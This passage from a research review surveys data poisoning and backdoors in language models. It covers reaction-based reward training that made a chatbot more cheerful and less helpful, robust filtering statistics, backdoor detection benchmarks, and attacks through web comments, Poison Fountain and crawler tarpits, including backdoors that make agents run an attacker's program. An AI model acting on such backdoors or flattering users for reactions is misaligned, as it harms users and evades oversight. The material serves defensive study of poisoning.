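| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
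| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 to 19 percent. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The word "bye" became more common because people often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation. In the training data, messages containing the word were twice as likely to receive a heart. At the highest weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to someone who was still typing. Both Love-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and had a more cheerful tone.

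Han and colleagues describe the Love objective as compatible with helpfulness and safety. For helpfulness, this is fair at the lower weight, but at the higher weight the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones. The researchers suggest counting hearts only for responses that are already helpful enough, but they had not tried this.

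The experiment makes OpenAI's account more plausible, since it shows that a modest weight on user reactions can change a model's personality and lower its helpfulness score. It doesn't confirm the account, because Meta's researchers did not measure sycophancy, and training on hearts may reward different behaviour from training on thumbs-ups.

### Consistent raters who measure the wrong thing

A rater is consistent if they give the same answer each time they see the same question. A consistent rater can still fail to measure what the developer wants to know. For example, a rater who always chooses the longer response would get perfect scores on the repeat, framing and order checks. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit of the checks. Someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" also passes, even if the developer meant "useful in practice".

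A reward model can have the same fault. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the Love model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate at which live users gave hearts. The model measured a response's appeal very reliably, but it was nearly useless for checking facts.

To find a shared bias, a developer needs gold questions whose right answer differs from the one the bias favors. Suppose Dana and the four other raters take a test of ten questions whose accurate answer is also the more flattering one. The four will average nine right and look competent. On ten questions whose flattering answer is wrong, the four will average one right, while Dana gets all ten. To write the second test, the developer must already suspect that raters are favoring flattering answers.

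If both answers are accurate, no such test can settle whether encouragement or criticism would be better for the person with the candle business. Raters who disagree about that may all be consistent, attentive and sincere, and weighting some above others means choosing whose values the model should follow.

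## What can be recovered from contaminated data without a trusted subset

Even when a question has a right answer, some of the data may be wrong or planted, and a developer without a trusted reference set doesn't know which part. Statisticians have studied how much they can learn from such data since the 1960s. They start with the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$, the share of corrupted points in the data.

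*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers an adversary who inspects $n$ clean data points and replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ of them with arbitrary points. The statistician receives only the altered set. A method that works in this setting also works against accidental corruption of up to $\varepsilon n$ points, since the adversary could have made the same changes.

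### A median and a mean

Suppose ten people estimate how many minutes a task takes. Nine give the answers 46 through 54, one each, and the tenth answers 5,000, so the contamination fraction is 10 percent. The nine honest answers average 50, but the mean of all ten is 545, while the median is 50.5. If the tenth answer were 5 million, the mean would be 500,045 and the median would still be 50.5. The median depends only on the middle of the sorted numbers, so an attacker would have to control about half of them to move it arbitrarily far.

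The median still has a small error, and more data doesn't remove it. If honest values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and someone replaces a random tenth of them with huge numbers, the median ends up about 0.14 too high. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no method can push the error below the order of $\varepsilon$, the fraction of corrupted values, because an attacker can add different bad points to two bell curves with slightly different centres and make the resulting mixtures identical.

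Training data is harder to protect than a set of single numbers because software usually represents each document as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Taking the median separately in each dimension leaves a small error in each, and across $d$ dimensions these errors can add up to a distance of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

Discarding the points furthest from the centre doesn't protect the mean. In 10,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, clean points lie about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the centre. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the data can put all the bad points at that same distance in one direction. This moves the mean by 1, even though none of the bad points is unusually far out.

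If the attacker had scattered the same points in random directions, their effects on the mean would mostly have cancelled. A robust method can therefore ignore many bad points and only has to find what Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers", which pull the mean in the same direction. Such a group can be detected by its effect on the variance. To move the mean by $\delta$, the bad points must lie on average $\delta/\varepsilon$ away along some direction, which adds about $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. In the example, the added variance is 100, while honest data has a variance of 1.

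### Spectral filtering

*Spectral filtering* is a procedure that looks for this trace. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced it, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) developed it further. It works in rounds:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the data and its covariance matrix, which records how much the points vary in every direction.
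2. Find the direction $v$ in which they vary most. If the variance there is no larger than honest data would produce, stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise, give each point the score $g(x) = (v \cdot (x-\mu))^2$, its squared distance from the mean along $v$. Remove the highest-scoring points or reduce their weights.
4. Go back to step 1.

In the example, $v$ is the attacker's direction. The bad points score about $99^2 = 9{,}801$ and honest points average about 2, so one round of filtering is enough. A more careful attacker would place the bad points closer in, where they overlap with honest ones, and the filter would then remove some of both.

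One version of step 3 multiplies the weight of each point in the top-scoring $\varepsilon$ share by $1 - g(x)/g_{\max}$, where $g_{\max}$ is the highest score. Another removes each of those points with probability $g(x)/g_{\max}$. The theoretical guarantees require the filter to remove at least as many bad points as good ones, on average. They are similar for both versions, but random removal is usually faster in practice because reweighting may reduce only one point's weight to zero in each round.

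If the honest data has variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the filtered mean is within order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true mean. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, though the number of data points required grows with the dimension. With 1 percent contamination ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the bound is $0.1\sigma$ up to a constant factor. No method can improve on the order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ without assuming more about the honest data.

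The guarantee assumes that the good data is stable, meaning that removing any $\varepsilon$ share of the good points leaves the mean and variance of the rest nearly unchanged in every direction. This assumption is harder to satisfy when a small group of good points lies far from the rest. If 1 percent of a corpus is in Welsh and its documents lie far from the others, they look just like an attacker's cluster, and the filter may delete them. The guarantee can still hold, since losing a small group may barely move the mean, but a developer who wanted a model to read Welsh has lost the text. Step 2 also requires a figure for how much good data varies, which is hard to obtain without a clean sample.

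Model training also uses an average, in this case of the gradients, which show how each example would change the parameters. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a robust estimator of the mean can therefore help build robust methods for tasks such as linear regression.

### The barrier at one half

Suppose half the pages about a drug give the dose as 5 mg and the other half, equally well written and consistent, give it as 50 mg. A reader couldn't tell from the pages alone which dose is right, and collecting more pages in the same proportions wouldn't help. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes the general case. If half the data is fake and differs from the real half only by a shift, no method can determine which half is real.

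Let $\alpha = 1-\varepsilon$ be the share of good data. When $\alpha$ is below one half, an attacker can build false groups of data as large and as coherent as the true one. If $\alpha$ is 20 percent, the attacker has enough points for four such groups. No algorithm can then reliably tell which group is true, but it can still produce a short list of candidate answers. *List-decodable learning*, which Charikar and colleagues took from earlier work on clustering, returns such a list with a guarantee that at least one answer is nearly right.

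Even when most of the data is bad, an algorithm can produce a short list of answers that includes one close to the truth. Bad data that resembles the good data can bias an answer only a little, and bad data that differs a lot forms a separate group, whose answer the algorithm can list separately. For estimating a mean, *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) gives a fast algorithm whose list has a length of order $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of good data. The list includes an answer within a distance of order $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$ of the truth, where $\sigma$ bounds the standard deviation of the good data in any direction. Both orders are the best possible. With 20 percent good data, and leaving constants aside, the list has about five answers, one of them within about $2.2\sigma$ of the truth.

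A developer can then use a few verified points to pick the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the semi-verified model, and expect that choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points. A few are enough because comparing two candidates only requires a point's position along the line between them. Honest data varies by about $\sigma$ in that one direction, although in 10,000 dimensions an honest point lies about $100\sigma$ from the true mean. If the candidates are $20\sigma$ apart, a single verified point will nearly always fall closer to the right one. If they are very close together, the choice hardly matters.

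Using the untrusted data greatly reduces the number of verified points needed, even though four fifths of that data is bad. The average of $n$ honest points in $d$ dimensions has an error of about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, so reaching $2.2\sigma$ in 10,000 dimensions with verified data alone would take about 2,000 points. Choosing from a list of five estimates made from the untrusted data should take only a handful.

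### When most raters are hostile

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied similar reasoning to a crowd of raters. In their model, a share $\alpha$ of the raters is reliable, and the others may answer however they like. The others may copy each other, which makes the agreement formula fail, and may know how the reliable raters behave. The project manager wants to find the best share $\beta$ of the items and can rate a few items personally.

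Reliable raters roughly agree about which items are best, so they form one large group. At most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size can exist. The manager could therefore rate some randomly chosen items personally and keep the large group that agrees best with those ratings.

Two raters in a large project have probably never rated the same item, so nobody can compare them directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead imagine a complete table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, where a 1 marks the rater's favourites. The reliable raters' rows would be nearly identical, which gives the table a simple structure. An algorithm fills in the table by looking for the simplest one that fits the available ratings, and it limits how many favourites each row may have. Without that limit, a spammer who gave top marks to half the items would outweigh an honest rater who gave them to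 a tenth.

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the manager accepts a selection whose average quality is $\tau$ below the best possible, the number of ratings needed from each rater, $k$, and from the manager, $k_0$, are of the order

$$k \sim \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\tau^4}, \qquad k_0 \sim \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\tau)}{\beta\,\tau^2}$$

If there are as many raters as items, neither the number of items each rater must rate nor the number the manager must check grows with the size of the project. The manager could check the same number of items for a million raters as for a billion, even if most of the raters are hostile.

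The actual numbers are less encouraging. If 20 percent of raters are reliable, the goal is to find the best fifth of the items, and the tolerance is 0.1, the formulas give about 2,800 ratings by the manager and 6.25 million by each rater, ignoring constant factors. Steinhardt and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for raters can probably be improved, while the manager's is already close to the best possible. The result shows that recovery is possible in principle and that the manager's share of the work can stay modest.

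The manager still has to check some items. If fewer than half the raters are reliable, the hostile ones could rate in the same pattern as the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, praising item 7 where reliable raters praise item 3. Only an outside judgment can separate the two groups. Rating items after the crowd has finished also helps the manager, because hostile raters can no longer adapt.

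Reliable raters who match the manager's view of an item only 60 percent of the time are good enough, if their errors are independent. "Reliable" here means that a rater ranks items roughly as the manager does, so on a question of taste the procedure would keep the raters who agree with the manager and discard the rest.

Zeng and Shen's algorithm checks only the items on which raters disagree, so it needs a cut-off for how much agreement is enough to skip the check. If 20 percent of raters are honest and err 1 percent of the time, a wrong answer can get at most about 80.2 percent of the vote, so an answer with a larger majority needs no check, and hostile raters can avoid exposure only by answering correctly.

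### Weighting whole sources

A developer who does have a small reference set can use it to weight entire sources. In *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2019) compute a discrepancy $d_i$ between each source $i$ and the reference set. This is the largest gap, for any classifier of the chosen type, between its error on the source and its error on the reference set. For yes-or-no labels, they estimate it by flipping the labels in one of the sets and training a classifier on both together. If the classifier does well, some rule fits one set and fails on the other, so the discrepancy is large.

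The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and minimise

$$\sum_i w_i\, d_i + \lambda \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{m_i}}$$

where $m_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over as much data as possible. With $\lambda$ at zero, all the weight goes to the closest source, and with a very large $\lambda$, every example counts equally.

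In a test on Amazon reviews of 957 products, a learner had to tell positive reviews of one product from negative ones. It had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the others. Weighting the sources gave an error of 28.9 percent, compared with 30.1 percent for the trusted reviews alone and 31.2 percent for all the data weighted equally. The gain is modest because the 100 trusted reviews were enough to achieve most of that accuracy. Three methods that combined the sources through medians had errors of about 33 percent.

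The advantage was clearer when Konstantinov and Lampert corrupted the sources deliberately. They divided animal photographs into one trusted group and 59 others, then damaged the images or labels in some of the 59. With 50 groups corrupted, source weighting clearly beat using the trusted group alone in 442 of 510 tests and tied in the rest. With all 59 corrupted, the two tied in every test. The median methods worked reasonably well until about half the groups were bad and then failed, as the barrier at one half would suggest.

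### Why a good average can hide a backdoor

Source weighting does little against a source in which only a few examples are poisoned. If 1 percent of a source is poisoned and the rest matches the reference set, its discrepancy is at most 0.01, because changing 1 percent of the examples can change an error rate by at most one percentage point. An error rate measured on 100 reviews has a sampling error of nearly five points, so the poisoned source would get about the same weight as a clean one.

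The guarantee for spectral filtering has the same gap, because it bounds the error in an average. A backdoor changes a model's behaviour on rare inputs and leaves its average behaviour intact. Researchers have installed backdoors in language models with as few as 250 poisoned documents. If one document in a million is poisoned, the bound $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is $0.001\sigma$, and a filter could meet it without removing any of the poisoned documents.

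In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) tried several robust training methods on image classifiers. These methods were designed to protect average accuracy, and they did not reliably detect backdoor examples. The attacked models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary test images, so an accuracy test would not have raised suspicion either.

### Traces inside the network

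Tran and colleagues got better results by applying the filter to a network's internal representations of the images. A network that has learned a backdoor must respond strongly to the trigger, so poisoned examples should stand out more in these representations than in the raw data. Their method first trains a network on all the data, including the poisoned examples. For each label, it finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples furthest out along it. It then trains a new network on the remaining data.

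The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training images for each of ten labels. The attacker added up to 500 images with a small coloured mark and a false label, such as marked planes labelled as birds. In nine of the 16 main tests, the filter removed every poisoned image. In the worst one, it missed 57 of 250, but the new network misread only 2 percent of marked test images, down from 74 percent. This was close to the 1.2 percent for a clean network.

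The method has a high rate of false alarms by design, which is tolerable when data is plentiful. For every label, it removes 1.5 times as many images as the defender thinks an attacker could have added. If the defender assumes a limit of 250, the method removes 375 images per label and discards at least 3,500 of the 50,000 honest images overall.

Poison is harder to filter out when it is rare. Tran and colleagues prove that their filter works if the average good and poisoned representations are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of poisoned data. This distance is about $11\sigma$ at 5 percent contamination and about $2{,}450\sigma$ at one in a million. The filter may work at smaller distances than the proof requires, but a tiny group of poisoned examples still has to lie very far from the rest to affect the direction of greatest variance.

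*Activation clustering* sorts examples into groups instead of ranking them. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) recorded the activations of a network's last hidden layer on each training example, then split the examples with each label into two clusters. In one test, they added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. When these poisoned reviews made up 10 percent of the negative class, the clusters separated them perfectly from the clean ones. On handwritten digits with the same share of poisoned examples, the method was 99.97 percent accurate, compared with 58.6 percent for clustering the raw images.

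The algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Cluster size is an unreliable guide, since one clean class split 30 to 70 and one poisoned class split 29 to 71. A better test was to train a new network without the suspect cluster and see how it classified those examples. The new network mostly gave clean examples their recorded label and poisoned ones their original label. The method assumes that poison makes up less than half of any class.

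Attackers soon found ways around both spectral filtering and activation clustering. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images looked like correctly labeled examples. The spectral filter flagged 135 images in a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones, and in most tests it caught none of the poisoned images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clusters separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), activation clustering gave many clean sets of images higher suspicion scores than it gave sets with backdoor images.

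Both methods also examine the training examples one label at a time, but pretraining text has no such labels. People who download a language model also usually don't have its training data.

### Screening a finished model

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark for that last situation. In this benchmark, the defender has a model's weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. The benchmark has about 800 backdoored models, built from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, for example, and others label dangerous prompts as safe. In most of them, 10 percent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, which is far more than a web attacker would need.

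The simplest search was the most successful. It added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A real defender would have neither advantage, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on detection than to a realistic rate. Three searches that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, but instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor.

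Jailbreaks are also the main source of false alarms. When Hughes and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model for refusals, the median non-trigger token produced the bad behaviour 53 percent of the time. In a safety classifier built from another model, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97 percent of random candidates also flipped the label. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th. The paper gives no overall false-alarm rate.

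The researchers could remove most of these decoys with a second measurement, which estimates how strongly a candidate suppresses the link between the input and the parameters behind the normal behaviour. Planted triggers mostly suppressed this link more than jailbreaks did. The researchers also found that some backdoors shifted a model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by up to 10 percent. But they measured that shift against a clean version of the same model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

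Triggers that consist of an idea are harder to identify. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 percent of the time. A defender could therefore discover that something was wrong without learning which trigger the attacker had planted.

Other detectors have performed better under easier conditions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.99 for detecting backdoor behaviour in language models, where two detectors based on internal activity performed close to chance. *Patronus* (2025) raised no false alarms on 15 clean models, but a detector that wrongly flags 18 percent of clean models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing that test. In backdoored models, Patronus sometimes flagged words that no attacker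 had planted.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a backdoor detector's false-alarm rate can rise when training settings change. Its detector, with a threshold set on clean models, flagged every backdoor in the study. But it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the models used to set the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. For one of the three model families, the threshold was based on a single clean model.

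## Poisoned web pages and the filters they meet

A backdoor is hard to find in a finished model, so developers would rather keep poisoned text out of the training data. Web pages already pass through curation filters before entering a corpus. These filters target spam and garbled text, but since they discard most of the web, they might discard most of the poisoned pages too. Whether that gives enough protection depends on how many poisoned pages an attacker needs and how many get through.

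### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether large training sets dilute poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model.

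The researchers judged success by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text and is high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, and 250 poisoned documents produced rises of more than 200. They chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has not been fine-tuned. They also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. More training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

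If the number of poisoned documents matters, not their share, even a filter that can't recognise poison gives some protection. Dropping a random 90 percent of pages leaves the share unchanged, but the attacker must plant ten times as many pages to get the same number into the corpus. Repeating high-scoring pages has the opposite effect. Olmo 3's rules allow an average repeat rate of up to 7 in the top quality tier, so a poisoned page there could appear about seven times. The 250 documents in the experiment were all different, so it is unclear how much those repeats would help an attacker.

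### A backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour and followed it through every stage of training. Their backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols or an ordinary-looking file path that contained a particular company's name. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public corpus of filtered web pages, and made 0.1 percent of the text poison. They then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, using only clean data in the form of example answers, DPO and reinforcement learning.

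| Model and trigger | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, file path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion, file path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion, file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 4 billion, rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline success rate of about 92 percent counts a prompt as a success if the agent produces the malicious command in any of 32 tries. This fairly measures the danger of an agent that many people use many times. For one person making one request, the risk was closer to one in two. These figures are averages over three training runs, in which the success rate per try for the largest model with the file-path trigger ranged from 37 to 62 percent.

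Later training on clean data did not remove this backdoor. The largest model's 32-try rate averaged only 30.2 percent straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format of the agent's conversations. The rate was 92.0 percent after training on example answers, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. The backdoor also did not show up on standard benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent and the clean one scored 58.3 percent.

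The poison rate of 0.1 percent meant about 500,000 documents here, 2,000 times the 250 that produced gibberish. With 2,500 documents, the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries on only 1.4 percent of prompts. That was a single run with the rare string, so nobody yet knows how well the file-path trigger would work with so few documents. The 250-document figure and the 92 percent success rate therefore come from different attacks. Hu and colleagues also added their poison to an already filtered corpus, so their experiment shows what such text can do once it is in the training data, but not how much of it would get past the filters.

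### From a comment section to a corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much would get there if an attacker used public comment sections. They multiplied the chances of getting past each stage:

$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 percent had comments. The researchers replaced the comments in archived copies of pages with short planted texts, without posting anything on real websites. They then ran the pages through software that extracts readable text, which preserved 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Next, they applied the filters from Olmo 3's pipeline. The simple rules kept 28.8 percent of the pages, the English filter kept 40.4 percent of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1 percent of the rest,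 so 5.5 percent passed all three.

At a success rate of 0.13 percent, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take roughly 190,000 attempts on randomly chosen pages. Nearly all of them would fail immediately because only about 6,500 of those pages would have comments. Graf and colleagues think automated software could make that many attempts.

The estimate is rough, and it could make the attack look easier than it is. A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In the researchers' breakdown of comment platforms, only 23 percent of pages with comments let people post without an account. If attackers could use only those pages, they would need more than 800,000 attempts instead of 190,000, and some sites would still block automated posts. The threshold of 250 documents also comes from documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. The planted comments averaged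 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3 percent as much text. But a pipeline with looser filters than Olmo 3's would let more of the comments through.

Pages with planted comments passed the filters 5.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.2 percent for pages with ordinary comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters removed most of the planted comments because they remove most pages of any kind. They score whole documents, and 40 words in a page of 1,000 can't change the score much. One page passed the quality classifier even with a test comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia. When the researchers had a language model revise such comments over several rounds to improve their chances, they did not get through significantly more often, which fits the idea that a page's score depends largely on the rest of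 its text.

Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they did not offer a way to poison Common Crawl. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its archived pages, because the content loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

Graf and colleagues tested whether planted comments would affect a model by training models on claims that one company was better than a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped. The table shows the increase in this rate over a clean model, in percentage points, when 0.1 percent of the training tokens were poison.

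| Parameters | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and it generally removed more in larger models. The agents showed the opposite pattern, with larger models keeping the backdoor better. This may be because the two attacks planted different things. Fine-tuning changes how a model answers questions in general, including questions about aircraft makers, but clean examples may never affect a rule that applies only when a certain file path appears. The model sizes also barely overlap, so the comparison is inconclusive.

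### Poison Fountain and crawler tarpits

Some people are already trying to feed AI crawlers bad data. Poison Fountain, a project that drew press attention in January 2026, offers website owners an endless supply of flawed text and code to serve to crawlers. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore (2026), who quoted that aim in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, left open whether AI companies could easily filter the material out.

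Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked 322 of them by hand for false facts, broken logic and misused or invented programming functions. They found at least one such defect in 66.5 percent of the code samples and 69.6 percent of the text samples. One program had two branches swapped, so it saved an empty value when it had data to save. A sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist.

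The researchers then ran the code through the public filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of coding models. The pipeline kept 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked samples that passed, 65.2 percent were defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The pipeline checks the form of a program, and 99.7 percent of Poison Fountain's code had valid syntax.

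This is good evidence that the pipeline can't detect wrong code, but it doesn't show that Poison Fountain has contaminated any code model. StarCoder2's data comes from code repositories, while Poison Fountain responds to requests for web pages, so someone would have to upload the code to a repository first. The hand check also covered only Poison Fountain's output. Ordinary GitHub code has bugs too, and without its defect rate it's unclear how unusual 66.5 percent is.

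Whether poisoned text survived filtering depended heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the pipelines behind FineWeb, DCLM's corpus and C4, an older collection of web text. They also tested Nepenthes and Iocaine, two crawler tarpits, which waste a crawler's time with a maze of generated pages that link to one another.

| Text | FineWeb pipeline | C4 pipeline | DCLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
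| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text passed two of the pipelines more often than unfiltered web pages did, but that comparison makes the filters look less effective than they are, because only 28 percent of the unfiltered pages were in English. Real technical documentation is a better comparison, since most of Poison Fountain's text imitates it. Most of the rejected Poison Fountain text broke a single rule, which requires most words to contain a letter, and that rule rejected real documentation even more often. The filters responded to the text's format and could not detect its errors.

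DCLM's pipeline let through only 0.1 percent of Poison Fountain's text, but it also rejected nearly 99 percent of pages taken from FineWeb. Its learned quality classifier, used alone, put 42.6 percent of the poisoned text above the cut-off, compared with 11.2 percent of real English pages from the crawl, so other steps must have rejected most of it. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also scored Poison Fountain's text slightly higher on average than ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 versus 1.14), but this matters less in practice because both averages are far below the usual cut-off of 3.

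Tarpit text is often plain nonsense, yet some of it passes the filters. Text from one blogger's tarpit survived FineWeb's pipeline 69.1 percent of the time. When the researchers recreated the tarpit's page layout and filled it with machine-generated nonsense, 91.9 percent of the pages survived. Changing one feature of the formatting cut this to 16.4 percent, although the text was just as nonsensical.

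Some of this output is already in Common Crawl's public archives. In the collections from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 different documents from three sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. Nepenthes accounted for 495, the blogger's tarpit for 55 and Poison Fountain for 14. They also found 4,353 more from two other sites, both run by Iocaine's developer.

The researchers also searched 443 million FineWeb documents and found one page from Nepenthes, which shows that generated text can pass every step from a tarpit to a released corpus. One sentence on the page places "the Red Sox against the Dutch" outside the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter classified the page as English with 98.5 percent confidence. The search couldn't have found anything from Poison Fountain, because FineWeb's crawls end in June 2025. One page of nonsense among hundreds of millions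 is very unlikely to harm a model, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train any models on this output.

### Fluent poison and word salad

A quality classifier can defend very well against some poison. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) developed a way for dataset owners to check whether someone has trained a model on their text. The owner adds specially computed passages to the dataset, and a model trained on them learns to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the data. The method worked when these passages made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens, and it did not harm the models' benchmark results.

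Bouaziz and colleagues ran a quality classifier from Nvidia over these passages, and it rated every one as low quality. The passages are strings of unrelated words and fragments, because a program chose the tokens for their effect on the model's parameters without requiring them to make sense. The researchers acknowledge that the method isn't stealthy. They also suggest filtering by perplexity, but the evidence for that is harder to interpret. They report an average perplexity of 8.6, which would be unremarkable for ordinary prose unless the figure is a logarithm, and they give no figure for clean text.

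Poison Fountain's text, at the other extreme, had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a filter that dropped unpredictable text would be more likely to keep it than real web pages. The classifiers in both studies gave higher scores to text that read like normal writing, whatever its effect on a model.

This also makes the figure of 250 documents less alarming. Each document contained hundreds of random tokens, and a strict quality filter would probably have rejected many of them, though Souly and colleagues didn't test one. The attacks shown to work with the least poisoned data thus rely on text that is relatively easy to catch, and an attacker would have to write fluent text to get past a filter that catches it.

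Fluent writing doesn't seem to weaken an attack, though. In Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model, poison written as sample conversations led to the malicious command on 3.2 percent of prompts with the file-path trigger, while ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact led to it on 92.7 percent. The conversations would also have been easier to filter out, since their format is distinctive. The most important number missing from this research is the minimum number of fluent documents an attack would need.

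Filters designed to find anomalies don't do much better with fluent poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 honest ones in a fine-tuning set of mathematics problems. Most of the filters found none of the poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues put three published poisoning attacks through their filters, and the poisoned and clean versions always survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other.

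### Duplicates, sources and origins

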